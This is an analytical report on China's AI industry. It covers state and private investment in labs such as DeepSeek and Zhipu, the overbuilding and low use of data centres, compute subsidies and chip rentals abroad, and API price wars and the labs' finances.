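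Government funds chose weaker companies than private investors did. At the time of investment, the average privately backed company had produced about three times as much software as the average state-backed one. But the state-backed companies then grew faster, and their software production had risen by around 500% by the end of 2023.

Percentage growth from a low base can mislead, however. A company that goes from one product to six grows by 500%, while one that goes from three to fifteen grows by only 400% but adds more than twice as many products. The privately backed companies in the study still produced more in total.

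Among 4,115 companies that received both state and private investment, about 71% had a government investor first. Private investors were most likely to follow when a government fund had picked the company directly, especially if the company had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues suggest that private investors learn something from the fund's choice, perhaps about which companies will suit future policy.

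The study is good evidence against the idea that state funds mostly invest in hopeless companies, but weaker evidence that their money caused the growth. Officials may have picked companies that were about to win government contracts, and a count of software products does not show whether anyone wanted them. The keyword search also includes companies that only process data or automate factories. Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the cost.

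The results provide little evidence about the frontier labs, most of which had barely started by 2023, when the data end. Government funds also had their largest presence, relative to the number of AI companies, in poorer provinces with few private investors. The leading labs are in Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, where promising companies have many other possible sources of funding.

### How much do the leading labs need the state?

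DeepSeek is the best test because its finances changed so quickly. Several reports, including *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026), predicted that the state would lead DeepSeek's first outside funding round in June 2026. Instead, founder Liang Wenfeng was the largest investor, with about ¥20 billion (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). The national AI fund invested about ¥0.98 billion (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*).

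State-owned companies played a much larger part in the second round that October. *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026), citing The Information, puts their contribution at about 27%.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About ¥51 billion | ¥105.5 billion |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | About ¥400 billion | ¥615.5 billion |
| Largest investors | Liang (about ¥20 billion) | Tencent and the battery maker CATL (about ¥10 billion each) |
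| State's share of the round | 2% | About 27% |
| Main state investors | National AI fund | China Mobile, China Telecom, Citic Securities, CICC, China Life |

State-owned companies contributed 27% of the money in DeepSeek's second round but own only 4 to 5% of the company, because that round's investors together hold about 17%. The state-owned companies have no votes, because they invested through a partnership that keeps voting rights separate from investment. The national AI fund was the only first-round investor that did not go through such a partnership, so it may have a vote, but its stake is only about 0.2%.

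DeepSeek could have met its original fundraising target without state money. 杨 reports that it set out to raise ¥50 billion in the second round, then doubled the target, partly because the price of Nvidia's best chips kept rising and partly as protection against an AI bubble. Non-state investors supplied about ¥77 billion.

But state investors can offer more than money. Lin reported in June that DeepSeek preferred state-backed investors that could give it access to computing power. China Mobile and China Telecom, which run large networks of data centres, both joined the second round. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, Citic Securities was one of the round's largest investors. It is also preparing DeepSeek's planned listing in Shanghai.

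Zhipu has relied on the state for longer, and cities competed to invest in it. In March 2025 alone, it raised more than ¥1 billion from a group that included Hangzhou city funds, ¥500 million from a company owned by the city of Zhuhai, and ¥300 million from Chengdu. Shanghai state investors agreed to add ¥1 billion that July. Together, these sums were several times Zhipu's 2024 revenue of about ¥310 million. DeepSeek had no outside investors at the time.

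Zhipu now has other funding options, having listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. By June its market value was $95 billion. MiniMax, which listed the same month, and Moonshot both had early support from Alibaba and Tencent. StepFun raised money from Tencent and from Shanghai state funds. KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* finds that state-backed funds in Beijing and Shanghai now often lead the shareholder lists of AI companies. That seems true of many start-ups, but not of DeepSeek or the large technology companies.

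State customers matter more to some labs than to others. Beraja and colleagues put government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year and cite earlier work finding that orders for facial recognition encouraged innovation. Police and city governments were major customers for those earlier AI companies. Zhipu resembles them more than MiniMax does, because Zhipu has public-sector customers and MiniMax makes consumer apps.

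The state can also shape a lab without owning or buying anything. Regulators decide which companies may list in Shanghai, and mainland companies must register with them before listing in Hong Kong. In December 2025, Meta bought Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, for $2 billion. The following April, Chinese regulators ordered the companies to undo the deal. According to Lin, the regulators had never before used a foreign investment review to reverse a completed acquisition.

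### Who is steering?

In Gregory and Hammond's view, Beijing sets goals and offers money, and provincial and local governments compete to turn both into projects. The national funds, with their matching rules, and the local subsidies for computing power fit this pattern, as does the growth of humanoid robotics. The industry ministry named humanoid robots a priority in November 2023, and by Wang's count more than 150 manufacturers entered the market within two years. Unitree, one of the best known, raised money from Shenzhen, Beijing and Shanghai state funds.

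Orchestration describes the labs less convincingly. Beijing did not plan for a hedge fund to produce the country's most famous AI model. The term may be too strong even for the provinces. American Affairs notes that provinces with useful specialities, such as Guizhou with its cheap power for data centres, found them because of natural advantages rather than instructions from the central government.

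Lin argues that market competition drives Chinese AI as much as state direction does. Companies undercut each other and poach each other's researchers, while Beijing tries to claim the winners and control the damage. DeepSeek's history supports this argument more strongly than Lin's account of that history does. The state fund that Lin expected to lead the first funding round supplied almost none of the money, so the lab was even more independent than he thought. Four months later, state-owned companies bought in on a large scale, which fits his prediction that successful labs would be drawn towards the state.

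But the market Lin describes includes a great deal of government money. He counts more than 30 provincial governments that back rival AI companies, and Anhui's AI plan gives competition with other regions as a reason to invest. A start-up that survives on provincial money, as many solar companies did, is hardly a product of market forces. Lin's argument works best for DeepSeek and the technology giants, which could grow without such help.

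Chan focuses more on what the state wants than on how much it controls. He argues that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use across the economy rather than build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities across the board. Official targets support his argument: the AI Plus initiative measures adoption, and a related manufacturing plan calls for 1,000 industrial AI agents by 2027. Hangzhou pays a company ¥1 million for making a model open source but ¥5 million for a product with uses in manufacturing or heavy industry.

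State spending also suggests that Beijing doesn't expect the first country to build AGI to gain a decisive advantage. The state used less than 2% of the national AI fund's ¥60 billion for its stake in DeepSeek. If it expected such an advantage, it would probably have tried to give its leading lab more, although Liang might not have accepted.

Several labs want to build AGI. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu have said that AGI is their mission, and according to Jiang, Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek cared only about work that makes its models more intelligent. State-owned companies then invested about ¥28 billion in DeepSeek, knowing that the money would fund that work. Their reasons are not public. China Mobile may want better models for its customers, or a profit when DeepSeek lists.

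Chan attributes Beijing's emphasis on adoption partly to the labs' shortage of chips and capital. The four largest American technology companies planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026, roughly 12 times what Alibaba planned to spend over three years, so competing directly on model size would favour the United States. Gregory and Hammond think that Beijing has not settled on any single approach and see signs that officials are taking superintelligence more seriously. Singer and Sheehan find that Chinese AI policy has changed direction before, as leaders reassessed how far behind the country was and how well its economy was doing. A sudden American advance, or a much larger supply of Chinese chips, could change it again.

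## Did China build too many AI data centres?

China had more than 500 AI data centres in operation in June 2026 and almost 400 more planned or under construction, according to official figures in 赛格大道's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), a Chinese technology commentary. By most estimates they use about a third of their computing power. Yet Alibaba's chief executive says almost no chip in its cloud is idle, and Chinese labs rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia because they cannot get enough at home.

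Data centres are the part of the AI industry where local governments have acted most like they did in solar. But solar manufacturers could buy all the machines they needed, while a data centre may have land, power and a finished building and still lack good chips.

### The plan to move computing west

In 2022 Beijing launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a plan to send computing work from the crowded coast to inland regions with cheaper land and electricity. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) compares the plan to China's earlier projects to move water, electricity and gas across the country. The plan named eight hub regions and ten clusters of data centres. Three of the hubs are the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta, so a data centre in a hub may not be in the west.

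ChatGPT's release later that year gave cities a reason to build data centres specifically for AI. More than 30 cities were building or planning AI computing centres by March 2023, according to MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*. The head of the National Data Administration soon warned local governments against "blind and disorderly" construction. In April 2024 Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Centre, said that suppliers' sales plans were driving many projects and that China still lacked popular AI applications to use the centres' capacity (The Star's *Tech war* (2024)).

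Construction continued because local officials and AI companies measure success differently. 赛格大道 explains that officials report investment, racks and theoretical computing power, which a city can count before a data centre has any customers. Companies care about how many hours each chip is used and what a million tokens cost.

It is unclear how far the plan has moved computing west. The National Data Administration says that the eight hubs took more than 80% of new capacity in 2025 (赵, 2026, *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二*), but that figure includes the three coastal hubs. Irene and Nick argue in *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* that Beijing is backtracking. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a study of more than 1,000 sites by the research firm SemiAnalysis, instead describes an industry moving inland.

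### Where the famous numbers come from

Three figures appear in most accounts of the glut: more than 500 projects, 20 to 30% utilisation and more than 100 cancellations. The project count, which Wang repeats, came from the market research firm KZ Consulting through a March 2025 article in MIT Technology Review. It covers projects announced in 2023 and 2024, many of which had not been built, and is separate from the count of 500 centres operating in 2026.

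The other two come from a July 2025 Reuters investigation, which Malay Mail (2025) republished in full. Reuters counted 11 cancelled projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the following 18 months, about six times as many per year. But government procurement documents also showed that state investment in these centres rose tenfold, from ¥2.4 billion in 2023 to ¥24.7 billion in 2024, so the rise in cancellations does not show that a typical project had become more likely to fail.

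The 20 to 30% figure was an estimate from four unnamed people. Newer estimates are similar, although they measure different things. The table draws on 赛格大道 and on *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网.

| Estimate | Origin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30% used | Four people who spoke to Reuters, 2025 | Data centres from the local building boom |
| About 30% used | Research institute of the server maker Inspur | AI data centres nationwide |
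| 36.8% used | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank | 1.4 billion of 3.8 billion available chip-hours in 2025 |
| Less than 15% used | Science and Technology Daily | One western centre: under half of its racks filled, and under 30% of the installed servers' capacity used |
| Up to 80% idle | An estimate that the bank JPMorgan repeated | Data centres of every kind, including ordinary ones |

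CAICT's figure is the most precise, but it must leave out most of China's chips, probably including many that the large technology companies run for themselves. About 430,000 chips running all year would provide 3.8 billion chip-hours, and Chinese customers received about 4 million AI accelerator cards in 2025 alone, by IDC's count.

Low utilisation also does not always mean a data centre lacks customers. Fang Lei, chairman of the cloud company DataCanvas, told China Securities Journal (2026) that most customers other than model developers struggle to use more than 20% of the processors they rent for a single purpose. Fang's company charges only for the computing customers use, so he has an interest in stressing the waste. But if he is even roughly right, a data centre could rent out every chip and still report 30% utilisation.

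Empty racks are better evidence of overbuilding. 赛格大道 describes a new facility in western China that has room for 100,000 Chinese-made chips but had filled less than 20% of its racks. The article's evidence doesn't establish its claim that more than half of China's AI data centres stand empty, because average utilisation of 30% could also result from many centres each being partly used.

Publicly funded projects are also a small part of total spending. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent about $20 billion on capital investment in the second quarter of 2026, according to Everlyn and colleagues. That is several times the public procurement Reuters found for all of 2024, though not all of the $20 billion went into data centres. Most of the evidence of idle capacity concerns the local projects, while the shortages are mainly at the large companies.

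### How can chips be idle during a shortage?

Suppose ten towns each build a centre with 1,000 chips but find work for only 300 of them. Together they have 7,000 idle chips. A lab that needs 5,000 chips for one training run still cannot use them, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, and the connections between towns are far too slow.

CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) estimates that training a large general-purpose model takes a cluster of about 10,000 advanced chips. China had only 42 clusters of that size at the end of 2025. Even within one building, poor connections can waste most of the hardware. 观察者网 writes that a badly networked cluster of 1,000 chips may do less useful work than a well-tuned cluster of 200.

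Mixing chips from different makers causes further problems. Many local centres combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones, partly because officials quietly told them to favour domestic suppliers. Most AI software is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so engineers have to adapt it for each Chinese alternative. A customer may reasonably choose to wait for an Nvidia chip rather than spend months moving its software to an idle Huawei one.

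Demand has also changed since cities planned these centres. In 2023 and 2024, many cities expected local companies to train their own large models. Most of those companies have since found they only need to adapt an existing model or pay to use one. This should help the smaller centres, which CAICT considers adequate for inference. But inference customers usually buy tokens or a finished service from a cloud company, and a county that owns servers may have no such service to sell. Several speakers at a November 2026 conference urged data centres to sell services instead of hardware, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026).

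Distance probably matters less than the other problems. The western plan aimed for network delays of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025, and Reuters reported that many remote sites had missed the target. Longer delays can rule out financial trading, but they are tolerable for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer. Uneven demand over the day may be a larger obstacle. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai data centre company, said at the conference that capacity is tight at peak hours and idle at others, and that the rental market has no time-of-day pricing to spread the load.

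### When are compute subsidies worth the money?

Local governments have subsidised both building data centres and using them. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has an annual budget of ¥128 million for computing and AI, according to 廉 (2026). The budget includes ¥50 million of compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for computing power, and ¥20 million of vouchers for using AI models. The city has also set up a ¥3 billion investment fund for computing and related industries.

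A construction subsidy pays for capacity whether or not anyone wants it, as the shipyard entry subsidies did, while a voucher, like an electric car rebate, costs the city money only when somebody buys computing time. Vouchers are also most useful when chips are idle, since running an installed chip costs little more than its electricity. When every chip is busy, a voucher mostly shifts computing time from one customer to another. Hohhot's vouchers are too small to make much difference. They cost about 1% of the ¥5.1 billion budget for one centre that the western city of Qingyang started building in July 2026.

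*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reaches a related conclusion with a formal model of a market. One developer sells an AI model to two rival companies, which pay to adapt it with their own data and then compete for consumers. In this market, compute subsidies benefit consumers only if computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. When those costs are high, policies that increase price competition between the two companies work better. This suggests that a voucher could do little for consumers during a chip shortage and more once chips become cheap.

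Paying for capacity that stays partly idle can also make sense in theory. *Regulating a Monopolist through Capacity Control* (Zou, 2026) studies a regulator that can require a company to build capacity but cannot make the company use it. Without a requirement, a monopolist might build and use 60 units. If the regulator requires 100, the company may use 80, because the extra capacity is already paid for. Customers then get 20 more units than they would have without the requirement, although another 20 sit idle.

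Like this rule, China's local targets specify capacity and leave its use to the operator. But Zou's result depends on a monopolist that would otherwise build too little. Everlyn and colleagues track more than 60 data centre operators in China and find that developers compete heavily on price, so the case for making anyone build more is weak.

### Beijing's limits, and a boom in demand

In early 2025 the state planning agency began a national review of data centres. According to Reuters, the agency tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. It also wanted new projects to have a signed customer and a minimum rate of use. Sixth Tone reports that the agency also aimed to have at least 60% of the country's data centres online by the end of the year.

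Beijing is also trying to connect existing centres so that they can sell spare capacity through a national cloud service, and it aims to have common standards by 2028. In September 2026 the industry ministry said it could now monitor computing power nationwide (China Daily, *Nation's smart computing scale surges*, 2026). Monitoring may help match customers with idle chips, but it cannot combine small, distant clusters into one large enough for training.

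The limits have not stopped the competition for large projects. Qingyang's new centre and a planned computing network in Jinan are both designed for 100,000 chips. In *Backlash vs boom*, Chen (2026) describes towns and counties winning data centres from major cities. Total AI computing capacity reached 2,592 exaflops in September 2026, up 146% in a year (新华网's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026)). An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops. The total is theoretical capacity, so it includes idle chips.

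Demand has grown quickly too, largely because of AI agents. A simple question once used tens of tokens, while an agent's task can use hundreds of thousands, according to an IDC and Inspur report described in *《2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告》发布* (赵, 2026). Xie Rendong, a Tencent cloud executive, said in November that demand was growing three times as fast as supply. Inspur and Tencent both sell computing equipment or services, but independent accounts also describe shortages. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports that advanced capacity is scarce while older and less powerful chips are underused.

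Labs have responded partly by rationing. DeepSeek offered discounts for off-peak use in early 2025, and Zhipu capped daily sales of its coding subscription in January 2026 after users overloaded its servers.

### Renting abroad and building bigger clusters

Chinese factories cannot yet make up the shortage. 赛格大道 estimates that Chinese customers want at least 4.2 million domestic AI chips in 2026, while SMIC's most advanced production lines can make about 2.6 million. Labs therefore rent computing power abroad. The chips they rent never enter China, and as of September 2026 export controls did not ban Chinese engineers from using them over the internet.

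The largest cluster of overseas data centres is in the Malaysian state of Johor, where Chinese-backed projects account for about a third of the $49 billion in investment. Everlyn and colleagues expect the large Chinese technology companies to double their overseas leases to almost 4 gigawatts between 2026 and 2029. That figure excludes hundreds of thousands of Nvidia processors that the companies rent from Western cloud providers.

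These rentals matter most for training. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of an AI conference in Shanghai, reports that Chinese labs still train frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they use through offshore partners. Practitioners at the conference placed Huawei's chips about two generations behind the international leaders. In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. Tighter American rules on overseas rentals could therefore hurt the leading Chinese labs even while thousands of chips sit idle in western China.

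Huawei's Atlas 950 system links up to 8,192 of its weaker processors so that they behave more like one large computer. Huawei first displayed it at the conference and plans to release it in the last quarter of 2026. Graylin expects the system to help training more than it reduces the cost of inference. Triolo thinks state-backed clouds and telecoms companies will be the main early users, because labs with dependable access to Nvidia chips have little reason to switch their most important training runs. Zhipu has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips, so training on domestic chips is possible, but it takes engineers' time that rivals can spend improving their models.

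### Is overcapacity an advantage?

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in Arab News' *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage* that excess factories make China better at putting AI into physical products. Overcapacity made electric cars cheap, and more than 60% of those sold in China now have driver-assistance features. The cars collect data that can improve self-driving software. Zhang makes similar arguments about drones and industrial robots.

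This argument is persuasive for products that reach customers. Price wars put millions of cars on the road, and those cars are useful even if their makers lose money. But an idle server produces neither data nor a better model, and it loses value as newer chips arrive. Wang argues more broadly that overcapacity spreads technology by forcing prices down, but cheap computing on unsuitable chips does little for a lab that needs a large Nvidia cluster.

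China has an advantage in electricity and construction. The technology analyst Rui Ma concluded that China treats power for data centres as a solved problem (Fortune, 2025). Everlyn and colleagues find that developers there routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in less than a year. China's data centres together use only 1.68% of the country's electricity, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*.

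Cheap, plentiful power may encourage more overbuilding. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the new five-year plan treats computing as a source of electricity demand that planners should connect directly to clean energy. The government of a western province could want a data centre to use surplus wind and solar power, even if few AI companies want one.

Empty buildings and spare power would still be valuable if China gained access to many more advanced chips, whether from SMIC or through looser export controls. Buildings and power connections last for decades, so they lose less value than chips do while sitting idle. Some older sites would be less useful, because China's data centre industry grew up serving many small tenants, while American developers had years of experience with campuses for a few very large ones. But the United States will still have more than twice as much data centre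 capacity at the end of 2026, at 56 gigawatts to China's 24, so China would eventually need many more large sites even if some of its present ones never fill.

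## Are Chinese AI labs in the same kind of price war?

Cheap Chinese models that resemble one another are in a price war much like solar's. In late May 2026 Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, cut the price of one of its AI models by 99%. But a lab can still raise its prices if its chips are all busy or its model is clearly better than its rivals'. The same year, Moonshot charged more than three times as much for its new Kimi K3 model as for its predecessor, an increase solar manufacturers could not have made during a glut.

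### From 130 models to free chatbots

China had at least 130 large language models by July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, according to the brokerage CLSA. People in the industry called the competition the "war of a hundred models". The internet regulator had registered 117 generative AI services by March 2024 and 346 a year later, but many were applications that ran on another company's model. The government think tank CAICT tracked only 38 services from original Chinese developers in 2025, according to a summary by Software Engineering 3.0 Era, *2025 Large Model Service Performance Report*.

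Developers sell access to their models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. They charge per million tokens, with one price for input (the text the customer sends) and a higher one for output (the text the model writes).

The first price war began in May 2024 with DeepSeek-V2. The model used about a tenth of its parameters for each token, which made it cheap to run, and DeepSeek charged ¥1 for input and ¥2 for output. Zhipu responded within a week, and the four large technology companies followed between 15 and 22 May.

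| Date in May 2024 | Company and model | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | DeepSeek-V2 | ¥1 |
| 11 | Zhipu, GLM-3 Turbo | ¥1, down from ¥5 |
| 15 | ByteDance, Doubao Pro | ¥0.8 |
| 21 | Alibaba, Qwen-Long | ¥0.5, down from ¥20 |
| 21 | Baidu, Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | Free |
| 22 | Tencent, Hunyuan Lite | Free, down from ¥8 |

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said later that he had set the price slightly above cost and had not expected to start a price war. The research firm Gartner reported in *中国大语言模型启动价格战* (2024) that several developers had cut API prices by more than 90%. It expected the cuts to have little short-term effect on business customers, most of whom were still at an early stage with the technology.

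Chatbots became free in 2025. Baidu had charged ¥59.9 a month for the best version of Ernie Bot, but dropped the fee that April after DeepSeek's free app became hugely popular. By the Lunar New Year of 2026, companies were paying people to use their chatbots. Alibaba alone set aside ¥3 billion for giveaways to promote its Qwen app.

### The split of 2026

DeepSeek's prices show why the trend is hard to describe in one word. The 2026 figures in the table come from 北京商报's *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别“极致性价比”* (2026), except April's, which is calculated from the size of the May cut.

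| Date | Model | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | V2 | ¥2 |
| January 2025 | R1 | ¥16 |
| September 2025 | V3.2 | ¥3 |
| April 2026 | V4-Pro | About ¥24 |
| Late May 2026 | V4-Pro | ¥6 |
| August 2026 | V4-Pro | ¥27 at peak hours, ¥13.5 at other times |

The May 2026 cut set off another round of price cuts. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Tencent cut the price of one of its models by nearly 70%, MiniMax halved the price of its new M3, and Alibaba offered its newest Qwen model at half price during a shopping festival. In *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (Global Times, 2026), an industry insider said DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity needed to generate the tokens, and a Beijing researcher expected low prices to become the norm.

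Low prices lasted less than three months at DeepSeek. At the end of June, the company said it planned to double its rates at busy times, which DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compares to electricity markets. The increase that took effect on 17 August was much larger. Peak hours run from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time, and everything costs half as much outside them. Even so, the peak price for output is only about an eighth above what DeepSeek charged in April, so much of the August increase reversed the May cut.

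V4-Pro's peak-hour price for cached input rose twelvefold, but customers' bills rose by less. Cached input is text the model has already processed, and it is billed at a much lower rate than new input. Suppose an AI agent reads a million tokens, 90% of them cached, and writes 20,000. That task cost ¥0.44 before the increase and now costs ¥1.71 at peak hours and ¥0.86 at other times.

Zhipu raised its prices three times in 2026. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said the increases returned prices to normal commercial value and that long-term low-price competition was bad for the industry, according to 证券日报网's *词元涨价之后 谁在为AI付费？* (2026). Kimi K3's output price, ¥100 per million tokens, was the highest among the three labs. But small models and basic open-weight models had no comparable increase, so 证券日报网 describes a market separating into tiers rather than a collective price rise.

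The bottom tier is very cheap. China Telecom, a state-owned company, sells households packages of 10 million to 80 million tokens a month, according to 人民日报 (2026). The largest package works out at about ¥0.62 per million tokens. Prices are being cut in the top tier too. At the end of August, Reuters reporters Mo and Baptista listed Moonshot, along with Alibaba and ByteDance, among the rivals that were cutting prices and putting pressure on Zhipu.

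### Did the average price double?

CAICT's *大模型词元服务性能监测报告（2026年）* (2026) reports that the average price of Chinese models rose from ¥6.8 in the second half of 2025 to ¥13.46 in January to August 2026. CAICT published it on 23 October with an industry alliance and a laboratory of the industry ministry, and the figures have been widely reported. CAICT "normalised" the prices, meaning it converted each company's way of charging to a common basis.

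The previous year, CAICT collected prices from companies' developer documentation. If it did so again, ¥13.46 is an average of list prices, which can differ a lot from what customers pay. Suppose one model costs ¥2 and another ¥20, and customers buy nine times as many tokens from the cheaper one. The average list price is ¥11, but customers pay ¥3.80 on average. The average list price can also rise without any company charging more for the same product, if new models with higher prices replace old ones. In 2026, 47.8% of the models CAICT monitored could handle a million tokens at once, and such models cost more to run.

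Zhipu's accounts give some confirmation that prices really rose. Its average API price about doubled between the start of 2026 and the end of August. But Zhipu is only one lab, and it raised its prices more often than most.

Customers also bought far more tokens. CAICT estimates that China used about 500 trillion a day in June 2026, almost four times as many as in December. The National Data Administration counted 140 trillion in March, so the two bodies may be measuring different things. When prices and sales rise together, demand has usually grown faster than supply, whereas a price war over idle capacity could raise sales only by lowering prices.

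Chinese models remain much cheaper than foreign ones. CAICT puts the average price of typical foreign models released in 2026 at about ¥117.8, nearly nine times the Chinese figure. The gap for models of equal quality is probably smaller, because the foreign average covers only new releases from a few leading companies.

### One lab, four prices

A lab has already paid for training by the time it sets a price. Whether it can charge more than its running costs depends on how many chips are idle and how its model compares with others.

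Suppose a lab's chips can produce 100 billion tokens an hour, and each million tokens costs ¥2 to produce. Several rivals sell equally good models. At night they all have idle chips, so they undercut one another, as the ten plants did in the earlier example, until the price is about ¥2. During the working day, customers want more tokens than all the labs can produce, so the price rises until enough customers wait or give up. If that price is, say, ¥8, the lab earns ¥600,000 an hour above its running costs.

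Next, the lab releases a better model for writing software. It completes 90% of tasks, compared with 60% for its rivals' models. Each task uses a million tokens, and each failure costs the customer ¥50 of a programmer's time. Failures cost the customer an average of ¥5 per task with the new model and ¥20 with a rival's, so the new model is worth up to ¥15 more per million tokens.

| | Night, with idle chips everywhere | Day, with every chip busy |
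|---|---|---|
| Model similar to its rivals' | ¥2 | ¥8 |
| Better model | Up to ¥17 | Up to ¥23 |

A company can therefore have a very profitable product while it is in a ruinous price war. The cost of training affects none of the four prices, but it determines whether the lab can afford its next model. If training cost ¥2 billion and the lab sells 40 billion tokens an hour at ¥15 per million tokens above running costs, it will need 139 days to recover the money. If a rival matches the model after 60 days, the lab will have recovered only 43% by then.

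DeepSeek's peak pricing fits the difference between the columns. The company said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably" (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). But congestion does not explain why the price of output also rose 125% outside peak hours. DeepSeek had just released the finished version of V4-Pro, which came close to a leading American model in DeepSeek's own published tests. The company was also raising money and preparing to list its shares, so it had reason to show investors that it could charge more.

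Zhipu illustrates the difference between the rows. It released GLM-5.3-Flash at about a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2 while its average API price was doubling. Its chairman, Liu Debing, told analysts that the price of a given level of intelligence would keep falling, but that models that could do new kinds of tasks would still have pricing power (吕, 2026, *期内亏损收窄，智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争*). He also admitted that rivals quickly match a lead on any single benchmark.

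A price cut is not always a sign of a price war, because costs are also falling. A technician told Global Times that DeepSeek's V4 models need only 27% as much computing power as the previous generation. *词元(Token)经济的内涵特征、基本规律与发展策略* (欧阳 and 黄, 2026) describes a cycle in which lower costs lead to lower prices, which increase use and spread the fixed costs over more tokens. This cycle depends on having chips to serve the extra customers, and if a lab has none to spare, a price cut mostly makes customers wait longer.

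### What the labs earn and lose

Zhipu and MiniMax publish accounts because they are listed on the Hong Kong exchange. The adjusted losses in the table exclude share awards to staff and changes in the book value of financial instruments. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for an API is mostly computing. Zhipu's 2025 figures are from Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026), which uses the company's registered English name. MiniMax's are from its annual results.

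| | Zhipu, 2025 | MiniMax, 2025 | Zhipu, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | ¥724 million | $79 million | ¥954 million |
| Gross margin | 41.0% | 25.4% | 26.4% |
| Adjusted loss | ¥3,182 million | About $250 million | ¥1,964 million |
| Adjusted loss per 1 of revenue | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

In the first half of 2025, Zhipu earned 85% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers. In the first half of 2026, its API brought in 86.5% of revenue, or ¥825 million, up from ¥29 million a year earlier. The API's gross margin rose from −0.4% to 24.6%, according to *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%* (李, 2026). The company's overall margin still fell because revenue shifted away from installations, which had been more profitable per yuan of sales.

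Zhipu says its cost of producing a token fell by about 80% over the same period. If price and cost had been equal in January, doubling the price and cutting the cost by 80% would give a margin of about 90%. The reported margin of 24.6% is a six-month average that includes months before the later price increases, and Zhipu also sells fixed-price subscriptions to heavy users. Even so, the gap is so large that the 80% figure probably describes the company's best recent results rather than its typical costs.

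Zhipu's losses come from its research spending. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports ¥2,131 million in research and development spending and ¥252 million in gross profit for the half-year. AIX财经's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) calculates that the increase in gross profit was less than 30% of the increase in research spending.

Sales have since accelerated. Zhipu's managers said that its API revenue in August, multiplied by 12, came to $1.6 billion. That implies about ¥900 million in August, almost as much as in the first half of the year. At a margin of 24.6%, that would leave ¥221 million for research, which cost an average of ¥355 million a month in the first half. A margin of about 40% would cover that spending if it stayed the same. But it will probably rise, because Zhipu sold new shares worth HK$31.4 billion in July, partly to pay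 for training. Zhipu's revenue may also depend heavily on a few customers, as daily use by its ten largest increased 98-fold between January and August.

MiniMax is less exposed to prices in China, since it earned more than 70% of its 2025 revenue abroad. Moonshot and DeepSeek have not published full accounts. The Chinese press reported in February 2026 that Moonshot had earned more in 20 days after releasing its K2.5 model than in all of 2025, which suggests rapid growth from a small base.

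The best cost figures for DeepSeek cover a single day in February 2025. The company estimated that renting chips for inference cost $87,072, and that it would have earned $562,027 if it had sold every token at R1's full price. Actual revenue was much lower because most people used the free app or cheaper rates, and the calculation leaves out training costs. But it suggests that DeepSeek's prices at the time, though low, were still several times its running costs.

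A solar company in a glut loses money on the panels it sells, while Zhipu makes money on the tokens it sells but loses money overall because it spends far more on its next model. Zhipu's loss is healthier if it can eventually slow that spending. But if a model loses most of its customers within months of a better one's release, Zhipu will always have to spend on research to stay in business, and the difference from solar is smaller than it appears from its accounts.

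### How similar are models to panels and cars?

The table compares the three industries on the features that made earlier price wars so persistent.

| | Solar panels | Electric cars | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of products | Almost identical | Brands, designs and software differ | Very similar for simple tasks, less so for hard ones |
| When a company leaves | Its factory can reopen under a new owner | Same | Its chips can serve another lab, and its open weights remain available |
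| Local protection | Cities have rescued failing manufacturers | Same | Cities invest in labs and subsidise their customers, with no known rescue of a leading lab |
| Speed of obsolescence | A new type of cell took over in three years | A few years | Months |
| Rich parent companies | Few | Some | Many |

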